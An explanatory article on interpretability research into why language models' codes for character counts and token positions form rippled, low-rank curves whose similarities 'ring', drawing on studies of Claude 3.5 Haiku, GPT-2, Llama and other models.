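# Ringing in low-rank codes for counts and positions: why neighbour-only similarity produces rippled curves

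## What do ripples and ringing mean in a code for a number?

A neural network's code for a number is the set of vectors it uses for the successive values of a quantity, such as the count of characters in a line of text or the position of a word in a document. A vector is a list of numbers, or a point in a space of many dimensions, so a code for the values 1 to 150 is a set of 150 points. A curve drawn through the points in order may bend back and forth, and these bends are its ripples. The code may also show ringing, in which the similarity between one value's vector and the others falls as the values get further apart, turns negative and then rises again. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, took the term "ringing" from signal processing, where it means a temporary oscillation in response to a sharp peak. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language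 model made by Anthropic, keeps count of characters, and proposed that both patterns result from fitting many values into few dimensions.

### Three ways to store 150 values

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a starting vector, the embedding, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector (and, in its attention part, from the vectors of earlier tokens) and adds the result to the vector. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. A late layer can use the character count only if that sum contains it, alongside information about grammar, topic and everything else.

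The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues still expected those dimensions to be in heavy demand. A single feed-forward block, one of the two main parts of a layer, typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. So by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that could have added something to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one.

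The code with the fewest dimensions is a line, where the vector for *n* is *n* times one fixed vector. Neighbouring values must be far enough apart to distinguish despite noise, so the vector for 1 cannot be too short, and the vector for 150 must be 150 times as long. Gurnee and colleagues consider so wide a range of lengths a problem for transformer computations. Transformers also contain normalisation steps, which rescale the stream to a standard length before a layer uses it, so that mainly its direction matters. Seen from the origin, a straight line spans at most 180 degrees, however long it is. If 150 values share that angle evenly, neighbours are only about 1.2 degrees apart.

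At the other extreme, each value gets its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Representing one quantity this way takes 150 dimensions, about 4 per cent of a 3,584-dimensional stream. The values are then as distinct as they can be, but 42 is no closer to 43 than to 149. Gurnee and colleagues add that such a code does not tolerate noise in the estimate, presumably because a count that is off by one gets an unrelated direction.

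The compromise is a curve in a few dimensions. All the vectors can have similar lengths, with neighbours close together and distant values well apart. Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to need about six dimensions for 150 counts. On such a curve, values that should be unrelated interfere with each other. Suppose that only values within ten of each other should be similar. Then the ten vectors for 1, 16, 31 and so on up to 136 should all be mutually perpendicular, but six dimensions can hold only six such vectors. Some distant values must therefore have partly similar or partly opposed vectors.

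Real codes do not always fit just one of these descriptions. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regression trained on a model's activations to read out a quantity, can recover a number well even when the number lies on a curve. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) explains that a smoothly bent code can be straight enough locally for a linear read-out to work. A model may also use the straight part itself. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, while it picked the larger of two numbers. The numbers lay on a curved set, yet the researchers could change the model's answer by altering the activations along a single direction. They did not claim that the model depends on this direction.

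In some codes, values that are not neighbours can also be similar. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Convergent Evolution* that language models learn number features that repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10. On a feature with period 10, the number 12 matches 22 exactly and 13 only roughly. The argument about neighbour-only similarity does not cover such features, although they can also make similarity fall and rise again.

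### A similarity matrix with four values

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Dividing it by the product of their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The model also uses inner products: its attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, use them to determine which earlier tokens to draw on. Another weakness of the line is that the inner product of the vectors for *n* and *m* is a constant times *nm*, so it keeps growing with *n* and has no peak at *n* = *m*.

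A similarity matrix lists the inner products, or the cosines, for every pair of values; with inner products it is also called a Gram matrix. Take four values whose vectors have length 1, so that inner product and cosine coincide, and let only neighbours be similar:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

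The vectors for neighbouring values are at 60 degrees to each other, and all other pairs are at 90. The matrix is banded because its entries are zero beyond a fixed distance from the diagonal. It is also a Toeplitz matrix because each entry depends only on the distance *d* between the two values. The whole matrix can therefore be described by a function of that distance, called the kernel, with *f*(0) = 1, *f*(1) = 0.5 and *f*(*d*) = 0 for *d* ≥ 2. If 4 and 1 were also neighbours, as they would be if the values were arranged in a circle, the matrix would be circulant.

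Multiplying a matrix by a vector usually turns the vector in a new direction. An eigenvector is a non-zero vector that the multiplication only stretches or shrinks, and the factor is its eigenvalue. For the matrix above, (0.37, 0.60, 0.60, 0.37) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.81. The first row confirms it for the first entry: 1 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.67, which is 1.81 × 0.37. There are four such vectors, or modes:

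| Eigenvalue | at 1 | at 2 | at 3 | at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.81 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 1.31 | 0.60 | 0.37 | −0.37 | −0.60 |
| 0.69 | 0.60 | −0.37 | −0.37 | 0.60 |
| 0.19 | 0.37 | −0.60 | 0.60 | −0.37 |

Each row is a sine wave sampled at four points, and each wave oscillates faster than the one above it.

The modes also give coordinates for the vectors. Multiplying a mode's entries by the square root of its eigenvalue gives each value one coordinate, so the four modes together place value 1 at (0.50, 0.69, 0.50, 0.16). These vectors have exactly the inner products in the first table. The rank of a similarity matrix is the number of its non-zero eigenvalues, which equals the smallest number of dimensions that can hold such vectors. Here the rank is four, so vectors in three dimensions cannot match all the inner products exactly. Rank-*k* truncation reduces the dimensions by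 keeping the *k* modes with the largest eigenvalues and dropping the rest.

Before taking inner products, researchers usually average the residual stream over all tokens that share a value, which gives one mean vector per value. They then centre these vectors by subtracting their average from each one. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions in which the centred vectors vary most, and the eigenvalues of the centred similarity matrix give the share of the variance along each direction. In the four-value example, the first component accounts for 58 per cent of the variance and the first two account for 92 per cent. Keeping only the first *k* components gives a rank-*k* truncation of the centred matrix.

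Truncation and centring both change the similarities, as the row for value 1 shows:

| Similarity of value 1 to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four modes | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Three largest modes | 0.97 | 0.54 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Two largest modes | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.11 | −0.22 |
| All modes, after centring | 0.69 | 0.06 | −0.44 | −0.31 |

With three modes, the similarity falls below zero and then rises back above it, so even this small example rings. Each dip or rebound beside the central peak is a sidelobe. The last row has negative entries even though no mode has been removed, because centring forces every row to add up to zero. A negative similarity in centred data is therefore weak evidence of truncation, and so is a partial recovery near the end of a range.

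### Ripples without ringing, and ringing without ripples

"Ripples" describes the shape of the curve, and "ringing" the pattern in the similarities. The two descriptions are related, because a complete table of inner products fixes the vectors up to a rotation or reflection of the whole space, but either pattern can occur without the other.

The untruncated four-value matrix has ripples but no ringing. Its coordinates are waves, so the path from value 1 to value 4 swings back and forth along several axes, but no entry in the matrix is negative. The same is true of 150 values with a narrow band if the code keeps all 150 dimensions. A plot of the three leading coordinates would show a weaving curve, even though the similarities outside the band are exactly zero.

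The opposite case occurs when the digits 0 to 9 are placed evenly around a circle. The path always bends the same way, so it has no ripples, but the cosine between 0 and the other digits falls from 0.81 at digit 1 to 0.31 at 2, −0.31 at 3 and −1 at 5, then climbs back. The similarity rises again because the circle closes. The matrix has rank two from the start, and nothing has been cut from it.

A researcher who sees a rippled curve in a PCA plot, or off-diagonal stripes in a heat map of cosines, has not necessarily explained either pattern.

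### The argument in four steps

Gurnee and colleagues connect the two patterns by an argument whose parts rest on different kinds of support.

1. A good code for a count makes each value similar to its neighbours and unrelated to the rest, so the ideal similarity matrix is banded. This is a claim about models, or about what training rewards. Gurnee and colleagues introduce it as a supposition and derive the rest from it.

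2. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves. This is mathematics. It holds exactly when the values lie on a circle and the kernel is the same everywhere, and also for the small matrix above. Whether a trained model's similarities come close enough to that form is an empirical matter, and one known departure is dilation, the widening of the band as the count grows.

3. The model has room for only a few dimensions, so it keeps the largest modes and loses the others. Two statements meet here. It is a theorem that, for a similarity matrix, this choice gives the smallest total squared error of any matrix of the same rank. That training leads a model to anything near this optimum is a claim about models, since no step of training computes eigenvectors or discards them.

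4. The few slow waves that remain cannot add up to a narrow peak with flat zero on both sides, so sidelobes appear. This is mathematics again: once the ideal matrix and the number of modes are given, the depth of every trough follows by calculation.

Evidence from real models therefore has to address the first and third steps. Ringing alone establishes neither, because it can also come from a periodic code or from a researcher keeping six principal components and computing the similarities from those.

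## What was measured in models that count characters?

The direct evidence for ringing in character counts comes from Gurnee and colleagues' study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Source code, email archives, scanned articles and court rulings often have a fixed line width, and a language model must predict where each line ends to predict such text well.

A model receives each token as an integer that doesn't indicate the token's length. In one test prompt, lines are at most 50 characters long, and the current line has 42 characters when the next word should be the name of a chemical element. With the space before it, "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters and "aluminum" to 51, so only "aluminum" needs a new line. To break the line correctly, the model needs the number of characters already on it, the width of the earlier lines and the length of the next word.

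### From wrapped text to 150 vectors

Gurnee and colleagues took varied prose, removed every newline (the character that ends a line) and inserted new ones at the last word boundary within *k* characters, using 28 widths (*k* = 15, 20 and so on up to 150). By the third line, Haiku predicts newlines in the right places with high probability for every width. The character count of a token is the number of characters since the last newline, including the token's own.

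For each count from 1 to 150, the researchers then averaged the residual stream at layer 2 (numbered from 0) over all tokens with that count. Averaging removes whatever varies independently of the count, such as the topic of the text, but line width depends partly on the count. A count of 140 occurs only in text wrapped at 140, 145 or 150 characters, whereas a count of 10 occurs at all 28 widths. The mean vectors for high counts might therefore also carry some information about wide lines. The problem is probably small, because Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku represents line width on the newline tokens and not throughout the line.

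### Four descriptions of the count

A linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 accounts for 98.5 per cent of the variance in the character count (R² = 0.985). Over this range, its typical error is four or five characters. This good fit does not establish that the counts lie on a straight line.

The mean vectors do not lie on a line. One principal component would hold all the variance of points on a line, but these vectors need six to hold 95 per cent. In the first three components, the points trace a curve that resembles a helix, and in the next three a more complicated twist. Sine and cosine waves of the count capture at most 10 per cent less variance than the same number of principal components. A shorter range seems to need fewer dimensions. For the number of characters remaining before the end of the line, which Gurnee and colleagues studied only below 40, two components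 hold 92 per cent of the variance.

Their third description uses sparse features. To find these, researchers train a second, simpler network to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, drawn in this case from a list of 10 million features. Each feature has an encoder, which computes how active the feature is, and a decoder, which is the direction it adds to the sum. The training uses no labels, so nothing steers it towards character counts.

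Ten of Haiku's features track the character count. Each is active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and for most counts, two are active at once. Together they cover the whole range, much as place cells in a mammal's brain each respond to one part of a track. Later ranges are wider, which is one sign of dilation. A curve rebuilt from the ten features alone closely follows the curve of the mean vectors, with slight kinks near the feature directions. Some features also depend on more than the count. Of three that respond between about 20 and 45 characters, one is active at every line width, another responds more strongly on wide lines, and the third responds more strongly to tokens near the end of a line.

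The fourth description is a set of 150 logistic probes, one for each count, which Gurnee and colleagues trained jointly to classify tokens by their count. The probes have a root mean squared error of 5 characters, which makes them about as accurate as the linear regression. Six components hold 82 per cent of the variance of the probes' weight vectors, compared with 95 per cent for the mean vectors. The share is probably lower for the probes partly because a classifier has to separate neighbouring counts, and so also gives weight to directions in which the means differ only slightly.

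Haiku does use this information: when the researchers removed the six-dimensional subspace or replaced its contents, the model's line-breaking changed.

### Stripes beside the diagonal

The ringing first shows up when each probe is applied to tokens of every count. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the responses and plotted them in a 150-by-150 heat map of probes against true counts. The strongest responses form a diagonal band that widens as the count grows, with two fainter bands on each side. A probe for a given count therefore responds less and less as the true count moves away from that count, then more strongly again at a greater distance.

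The same pattern appears in the cosines between the vectors. The researchers computed similarity matrices for the mean vectors, the probe weights and the feature decoders. In all three, the cosine is positive for neighbouring counts, negative for counts further apart, and positive again for counts further apart still.

The mean vectors and the probes are not independent evidence, because both come from activations that the researchers had labelled with the count, and a quirk of the wrapped text could affect both. The decoders are better evidence because their training used no such labels. Dictionaries of three different sizes gave features with very similar ranges, and their decoders also showed ringing. But ten features can show the pattern only coarsely.

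Negative cosines alone would be weak evidence of ringing, because centring also produces them. Gurnee and colleagues do not specify whether they centred the mean vectors before comparing them. They probably did, since residual-stream vectors usually share a large common component that would otherwise push every cosine towards 1. The return to positive values is stronger evidence. If the original similarities form a narrow, non-negative band of constant width, centring makes every entry outside the band negative, so it cannot create a second positive stripe. The argument is a little weaker if the band widens, because centring could then leave some positive entries among the lowest counts, but this would not explain stripes that run alongside the diagonal over most of the range.

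The heat maps show that the similarities ring, and the stripes become stronger over the first few layers as the central peak narrows. Gurnee and colleagues did not compare the depth and spacing of the stripes with those a truncated band of the same width would produce. Outside researchers cannot easily make this comparison because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

### The curve in open models

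Several groups have since looked for the same structure in models with public weights. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026), published in February by the company T-Tech, is the broadest attempt. A page from January, HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), is almost certainly a draft of the same project, so the two count as one reproduction. The January page belongs to "ummagumm-a", one of the two accounts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that the February PDF links to. It also has a heading for Llama-3.1-8B, the model that the February version shows first. Its abstract breaks off in mid-sentence, just before it would have stated a result "contrary to the demonstration of Anthropic".

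Sinii and Balagansky took 1,000 documents from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and wrapped them at 150 characters. They measured how often a model's most probable next token contained a newline where the line should break. They then fitted a linear probe for the character count at every layer and applied PCA to the mean vectors from the layer where the probe did best.

| Model | Newline accuracy | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in first three components |
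|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not given | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (family) | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (family) | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

Much of this agrees with the Haiku study. In the models with high probe scores, the mean vectors form a smooth curve in order of count, and a few dimensions hold most of the variance. Sparse features again have hill-shaped responses. In each of the three models whose features Sinii and Balagansky examined, the 20 most count-sensitive features peak at counts spread over nearly the whole range. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the selected features reproduce most of the curve.

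GPT-2 is the exception, as even its largest version breaks lines correctly only 19.7 per cent of the time, while the much smaller Pythia-410m does so 63.8 per cent of the time. Sinii and Balagansky attribute the gap to training data and exposure to formatted text. GPT-2 also has a less orderly curve, but across the other models, a better linear probe fit does not reliably go with more accurate line-breaking. Pythia-160m has a slightly higher R² than Pythia-410m but little more than half its accuracy. Gemma-3-4B has a low R² although its family is among the best at the task, so it may store the count in a form that a linear probe misses.

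In the open models, the best layer is never one of the first two, whereas Haiku has an accurate count after layer 1. The open models also concentrate the variance in about three components. Their components four to six, where Haiku's curve has a second twist, are usually less regular. By the low-rank argument, a code with fewer strong modes corresponds to a broader band of similarity. The resulting coarser count would also be consistent with the lower probe scores, but nobody has shown that it causes them.

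Using a single line width makes the comparison less exact. When every line is about 150 characters long, a token at count 110 always has about 40 characters left, so it is impossible to tell from the mean vectors whether the model represents the count or the distance to the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues largely avoided this ambiguity by using 28 widths.

The web version, T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), gives the angle of each mean vector in the plane of the first two components and fits a straight line to these angles. The fitted period is 154.7 characters for Llama-3.1-8B, 154.2 for Qwen3-8B and 155.1 for Gemma-2-9B. Llama's curve turns in the same direction at 99.2 per cent of steps, compared with 57.7 per cent for GPT-2's. The fitted periods are close to both the line width and the length of the range studied, so they show that the curve makes about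 one turn from beginning to end. Testing whether the models adapt the turn to the line width would require wrapping the text at other widths and fitting the period again.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) obtained almost the same numbers for Llama-3.1-8B, again with a width of 150. Their probe also did best at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86 over counts from 20 to 150. Three components accounted for 96.8 per cent of the variance of the mean vectors, and the fitted period was 154.8. Two of the components rotate with the count, and the third rises almost steadily. Removing the three components sharply increased line-breaking errors, while removing three random directions had little or no effect.

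To test how much of the model's skill depends on the helix, they also fine-tuned the model to place its counts on a perfect helix with one turn, without giving it any feedback on its predictions. The average line-breaking error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on the task. But when they copied only the helix coordinates from the fine-tuned model into the original one, the error fell only to 12.9. Most of the improvement must therefore depend on changes outside those three dimensions. The helix summarises well where the mean vectors lie, but it doesn't fully describe the code that the model uses.

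Both groups tested whether the counts lie on a curve, but neither tested for ringing. Sinii and Balagansky used PCA plots and the steadiness of the rotation, and Todd and colleagues used the fit to an ideal helix. Neither test depends on whether distant counts have positive or negative cosines. If a cosine matrix for these models showed similarity rising again at long distances, that alone would not be evidence of ringing. On a circle with a period of 155, similarity is lowest at a distance of about 78 and then rises even without truncation, as it did for the ten digits. A single slow turn cannot produce Haiku's two extra bands on each side of the diagonal, however, because they require similarity to oscillate more than once within the range.

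*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) examines a different counting task in a larger Llama model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model sees several random strings of equal length and predicts where the next one will end. It represents the length of the earlier strings and the position in the current one on similar curves, which certain attention heads compare. The researchers computed cosines after centring, but used them to show that similarity is highest where position and length match, which can be true of a code with or without sidelobes. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study, so this evidence comes from another model and task, but not from an entirely separate group.

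### The curve during training

All of these studies examine models after pretraining. Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines how the curve forms. Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in synthetic text with one fixed width. During training, the network went through a phase change, a relatively sudden change in its abilities. It began to predict line breaks accurately as an ordered, one-dimensional curve for the character count emerged.

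Chaudhari tested the connection by removing the character-count subspace at different stages of training. Early on, this had no effect. As the curve approached its final shape, removing the subspace did more and more damage to the network's predictions and made it less likely to predict a line break. This is stronger evidence than the timing alone because it shows that the network came to depend on the subspace as the curve developed.

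Chaudhari identifies the change in the weights as escape from a saddle, a region where the training loss is nearly flat but falls in some directions and rises in others. Training can stall there until the weights move in a direction that lowers the loss. During the transition, the changes to the attention weights were low-rank, and the loss briefly curved downwards along one direction. Starting from smaller weights slowed the transition.

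The low-rank updates are relevant to the third step of the argument, that training keeps the largest modes and loses the rest. They suggest how a network could build a code from a few directions without explicit truncation. But the rank of a weight update is not the rank of the similarity matrix, and Chaudhari's finding is about an ordered curve, not sidelobes. Cosine matrices from successive stages of training would test this step more directly. If training added the modes in order of size, the similarity curve should start with a broad central peak. The peak should then narrow, and more sidelobes should appear beside it, as training added faster waves.

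## Do token positions and other quantities show the same pattern?

Both patterns had been found in a language model's code for token position more than two years before the Haiku study. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a separate vector for each of the 1,024 positions in its input. Before the first layer, the model adds each position's vector to the embedding of the token at that position. Without these vectors, attention would have much less information about the order of the tokens. The vectors start as random numbers, and nothing in the design makes those for neighbouring positions similar, so any similarity comes from training.

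### The helix in GPT-2

In July 2023, Adam Yedidia projected these vectors onto their top three principal components and found a helix. Gurnee and colleagues cite this work as one of the earliest observations of ringing and a rippled curve. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the three components account for about 90 per cent of the variance in the 768-dimensional vectors. The helix is clear in eight of nine GPT-2 models, including five from Stanford, and much fainter in the largest, GPT-2 XL. In OpenAI's versions, the first hundred or so positions deviate from the helix and lie further apart than later ones, which looks like a form of dilation.

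*Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (Gibson, 2025) found that, in three sizes of GPT-2, the lengths of the position vectors vary only moderately after those first hundred positions. Inner products and cosines should therefore show much the same pattern. Gibson's explanation for the similar lengths involves normalisation, which here rescales the sum of the token and position vectors. If position vectors differed in length, normalisation would shrink the same token more at some positions than at others. Position vectors of constant length largely prevent this because token and position vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of at most 0.15.

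Three components leave out a small part of the code, and capturing the position vectors of GPT-2 small very well takes about 30 directions. The strongest modes of these vectors are roughly sine waves of different frequencies across the 1,024 positions, as expected from the second step of the low-rank argument.

The model seems to need only a rough position from these vectors. Its output hardly changes when each run of ten neighbouring positions shares one averaged vector, but starts to degrade when the runs reach 50 or 100 positions. If positions 50 to 100 apart had to be unrelated, the range would contain 10 to 20 mutually perpendicular vectors, and the code would need about that many dimensions. This crude estimate is of the right order of magnitude.

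*Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* shows both patterns in a much smaller network. The inner products between nearby positions fall with distance and then oscillate, and the first two components appear to trace a helix.

The same post suggests another reason for the helix. Roughly the same transformation, a rotation combined with a small shift, can move every position on a helix by the same few steps, so an attention head can attend a few tokens back from anywhere in the text. A model might learn such a code even if it had dimensions to spare, so a helix is not in itself evidence for the low-rank argument.

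The number of turns could help distinguish the two explanations. Truncation keeps the slowest waves, so each component of a three-component code should complete at most about one and a half cycles. A helix with several turns would mean that the model used a faster wave and left out slower ones. The Stanford models have more loops than OpenAI's, so they are harder to explain with the low-rank argument.

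### Position in the later layers

GPT-2 adds its position vectors only once, before the first layer. To see what happens to the position information after that, Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the residual stream into four parts: an overall mean, a part that depends only on position, a part that depends only on the text, and a remainder. The position part is the mean vector at a given position across thousands of texts, minus the overall mean.

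Song and Zhong applied this method to sequences of 512 tokens in four models: GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2. In most layers of all four, the position parts form a smooth curve, often a spiral. The number of dimensions that stand out from the noise averages about 11 in GPT-2, 13 in BERT, 10 in BLOOM and 9 in Llama 2. In GPT-2, the residual-stream vectors become about eleven times longer in the first layer and almost perpendicular to their starting directions, so the later layers must form a new curve rather than carry the original position vectors forward.

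BLOOM and Llama 2 are more informative because they have no learned position vectors. BLOOM reduces attention to more distant tokens. Llama 2 uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which takes the vectors that attention heads compare and rotates each by an angle that depends on its position. Neither method adds anything to the residual stream, yet averaging the stream by position still gives a curve.

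The position part is much weaker in Llama 2's stream, though. On Song and Zhong's measure of relative size, it scores 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.14 in Llama 2 on the same collection of web text. Their figures also imply that one direction holds at least 95 per cent of the squared size of Llama 2's position parts in most of the layers they list, which leaves little for ripples. In GPT-2, one direction holds about half.

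The similarity matrices are smooth, in the sense that neighbouring entries differ little. In GPT-2, the three slowest waves in each direction of the matrix account for 95.4 per cent of its squared size, and the ten slowest for 99.7 per cent. Song and Zhong prove that smoothness of this kind forces a matrix to be close to low rank. Let *G* be the *T*-by-*T* similarity matrix of centred position vectors with length 1. For any *k*, there is a matrix *L*, built from only the *k* slowest cosine waves, such that

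‖*G* − *L*‖ / *T* ≤ 6*D* / (8*k*)ᵐ

The left side is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the error, divided by *T*. *D* measures how sharply the entries of *G* change. It comes from extending the matrix by mirror images, to avoid artificial jumps at its edges, and then taking differences between neighbouring entries *m* times in each direction. If *D* is small for *m* = 2, doubling the number of waves cuts the bound to a quarter.

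This result supports part of the low-rank argument but rests on a different assumption. Song and Zhong assume only that similarity changes gradually, not that it is confined to neighbours, and conclude that a few slow waves are enough. A similarity curve that declines gently over the whole range satisfies their assumption without ringing.

A narrow band changes too sharply for the theorem to be of much use. If 150 values resemble only those within ten of them, each extra order of differences multiplies *D* by roughly 15², or 225, while the denominator grows only by a factor of 8*k*. The bound starts to tighten only when *k* reaches about 30, so it provides no useful guarantee for six dimensions. Song and Zhong plot the similarity matrices but judge them by smoothness and do not report whether similarity rises again at larger distances.

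They also found an exception that depends on the training data. They trained a small transformer to add numbers written out digit by digit. Its position matrix has abrupt breaks, and the ten slowest waves account for only about half of its squared size. A version with RoPE was no smoother. In an addition problem, adjacent characters can have different roles, such as the last digit of one number and the plus sign after it, so there is less reason for their positions to look alike. The first step of the low-rank argument, that each value should resemble its neighbours, therefore doesn't hold for every task.

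### Models that oscillate and models that don't

In *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, Luo and Love (2025) compared the learned position vectors of several model families. They computed the cosine for every pair of positions, then averaged the cosines by distance. In the table, M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters.

| Family | Similarity oscillates with distance | Oscillation weak or lost |
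|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | all sizes | none |
| OPT (general text) | 350M | 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B |
| Galactica (academic papers) | 125M, 1.3B | 6.7B |
| CodeParrot (Python code) | 110M, 1.5B, unlike GPT-2 and each other | none |

So ringing is not universal, even among models that learn a vector for each position in the same way. Size alone doesn't explain the difference. The oscillation disappears in larger Galactica models, but even the smallest OPT model lacks it, and GPT-2 has it at every size.

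Training data has some effect too. Luo and Love also examined models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, trained only on neuroscience articles. In these models, similarity declines weakly over the first 450 tokens of distance, dips below zero and returns to zero without rising above it. Separate models trained on the text in normal, reversed and scrambled order all show this pattern, so normal word order is unlikely to be its cause.

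The low-rank argument predicts ringing only under certain conditions, so it is compatible with models that do not ring. Its first step fails if a model's similarity declines gradually over hundreds of positions, and its third step fails if the model gives position many dimensions. Similarity curves alone do not show which of these happened in OPT-6.7B. The model's weights are public, so counting the dimensions its position vectors fill could help settle this. A count in the hundreds would suggest that the model has enough dimensions to avoid ringing, while a count of about ten would suggest a broad similarity curve. Without such a count, fitting both columns of the table is only weak evidence for the argument, because it can accommodate either result.

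Luo and Love are puzzled by the oscillations and ask whether they help the model distinguish distant positions or are artefacts of training. They also observe that the peaks fall at different distances in different models. If the low-rank account is right, the oscillations need not serve a purpose, and their spacing should vary with the width of the band and the number of modes the model keeps. Researchers could measure both quantities in each model and use them to predict where the peaks fall.

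Most current models have no vectors of this kind. Luo and Love say that LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek use RoPE, and Gibson notes that modern models do not add position vectors to the stream. The results for GPT-2, OPT and Galactica are now mainly of historical interest.

RoPE oscillates because its designers built it from rotations. The position vectors of the original 2017 transformer also oscillate, because they are fixed sine and cosine waves. The similarity between these vectors falls with distance by design, with ripples as a by-product. Both are further cases in which similarity can fall and rise without truncation, so anyone studying position in a newer model has to separate what the model learned from what its designers built in.

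### Tables, colours, dates and curves

Besides character counts, Haiku has codes for the rows and columns of tables. Gurnee and colleagues studied tables in Markdown, a plain-text format that marks columns with vertical bars. In 20 synthetic tables, they found families of sparse features that respond to particular rows or columns. For larger tables, they trained probes to read out the row and column numbers. For both quantities, the inner products between the probes ring, and the first three principal components show a curve like the seam of a baseball, which bends up and down as it goes around. Gurnee and colleagues do not report the same check on mean vectors or feature decoders.

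Haiku's code for the length of a single token is also curved. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all tokens with the same number of characters, from 1 to 14. The averages trace a circle in the first two principal components and oscillate in the third, and the three together explain 70 per cent of the variance. This curve is present in the embeddings, before the first layer. There is also less need to compress 14 values into a few dimensions than 150 counts.

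The best evidence for colours, dates and years comes from Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They took vectors for colour names and days of the year from an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a single vector of 3,072 numbers. The colours form a bent loop in colour-wheel order, and the dates form another. For the years 1900 to 1999, they used activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, after a sparse autoencoder (a network that finds sparse features) isolated the part related to years. The years lie along a winding curve in almost perfect order (rank correlation above 0.99).

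Two-dimensional plots can hide such bends. Earlier work had shown the representations of the days of the week and the months in Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, as circles. When Modell and colleagues added a third component, they saw both loops weave up and down along it.

They also propose a theory of what distance along these curves means. Suppose the cosine between the vectors for two nearby values is 1 − *cd*², where *d* is the difference between the values and *c* is a constant. For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so the two vectors are √(2*c*) × *d* apart. Adding up many small steps shows that length along the curve is proportional to the difference in value.

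The theory also helps explain why the curves bend. If successive years had a cosine of 0.98, each step would have length 0.2, and the path from 1900 to 1999 would be 19.8 units long. A full circle around a sphere of radius 1 is only about 6.3 units long. The path must therefore either circle the sphere more than three times, which would put different years in the same place, or wind through further dimensions.

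Modell and colleagues offer a different reason for a model to use the extra dimensions. The layers of a network rely heavily on linear operations. A linear operation can read out the value itself from a simple arc, but it can also read out the value's square, its cube and more complicated functions from a curve that winds through more dimensions. On this view, the bends are useful to the model, not just a side effect of having too few dimensions. The statistics of words in text might also produce such curves even when the model has enough dimensions.

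None of this establishes ringing. The theory concerns only nearby values and doesn't determine the cosine between distant ones. Modell and colleagues plotted the cosine against distance for every pair, but they scored the plots with Chatterjee's coefficient. This measures how closely one quantity is a function of another, so a steady decline and a decline followed by a rebound can both score highly.

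The remaining example comes from InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. *Curve Detectors* describes neurons in this network that respond to curved lines. Each responds most strongly to one orientation and less as the curve turns away from it, and together they cover all orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to find additional detectors that fill gaps between the known ones. Gurnee and colleagues report that Gorton also observed ripples in these features, as their co-author Chris Olah had predicted. Orientation has no first or last value, so it is closer than a character count to the circle for which the wave argument is exact.

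| Quantity | Model | Ringing similarities | Rippled curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token position, learned vectors | GPT-2 | yes | yes, faint in GPT-2 XL |
| Token position, learned vectors | two-layer attention-only model | yes | yes |
| Token position, averaged over texts | GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM, Llama 2 | not reported | yes |
| Table row and column | Claude 3.5 Haiku | yes | yes |
| Token length | Claude 3.5 Haiku | not reported | yes |
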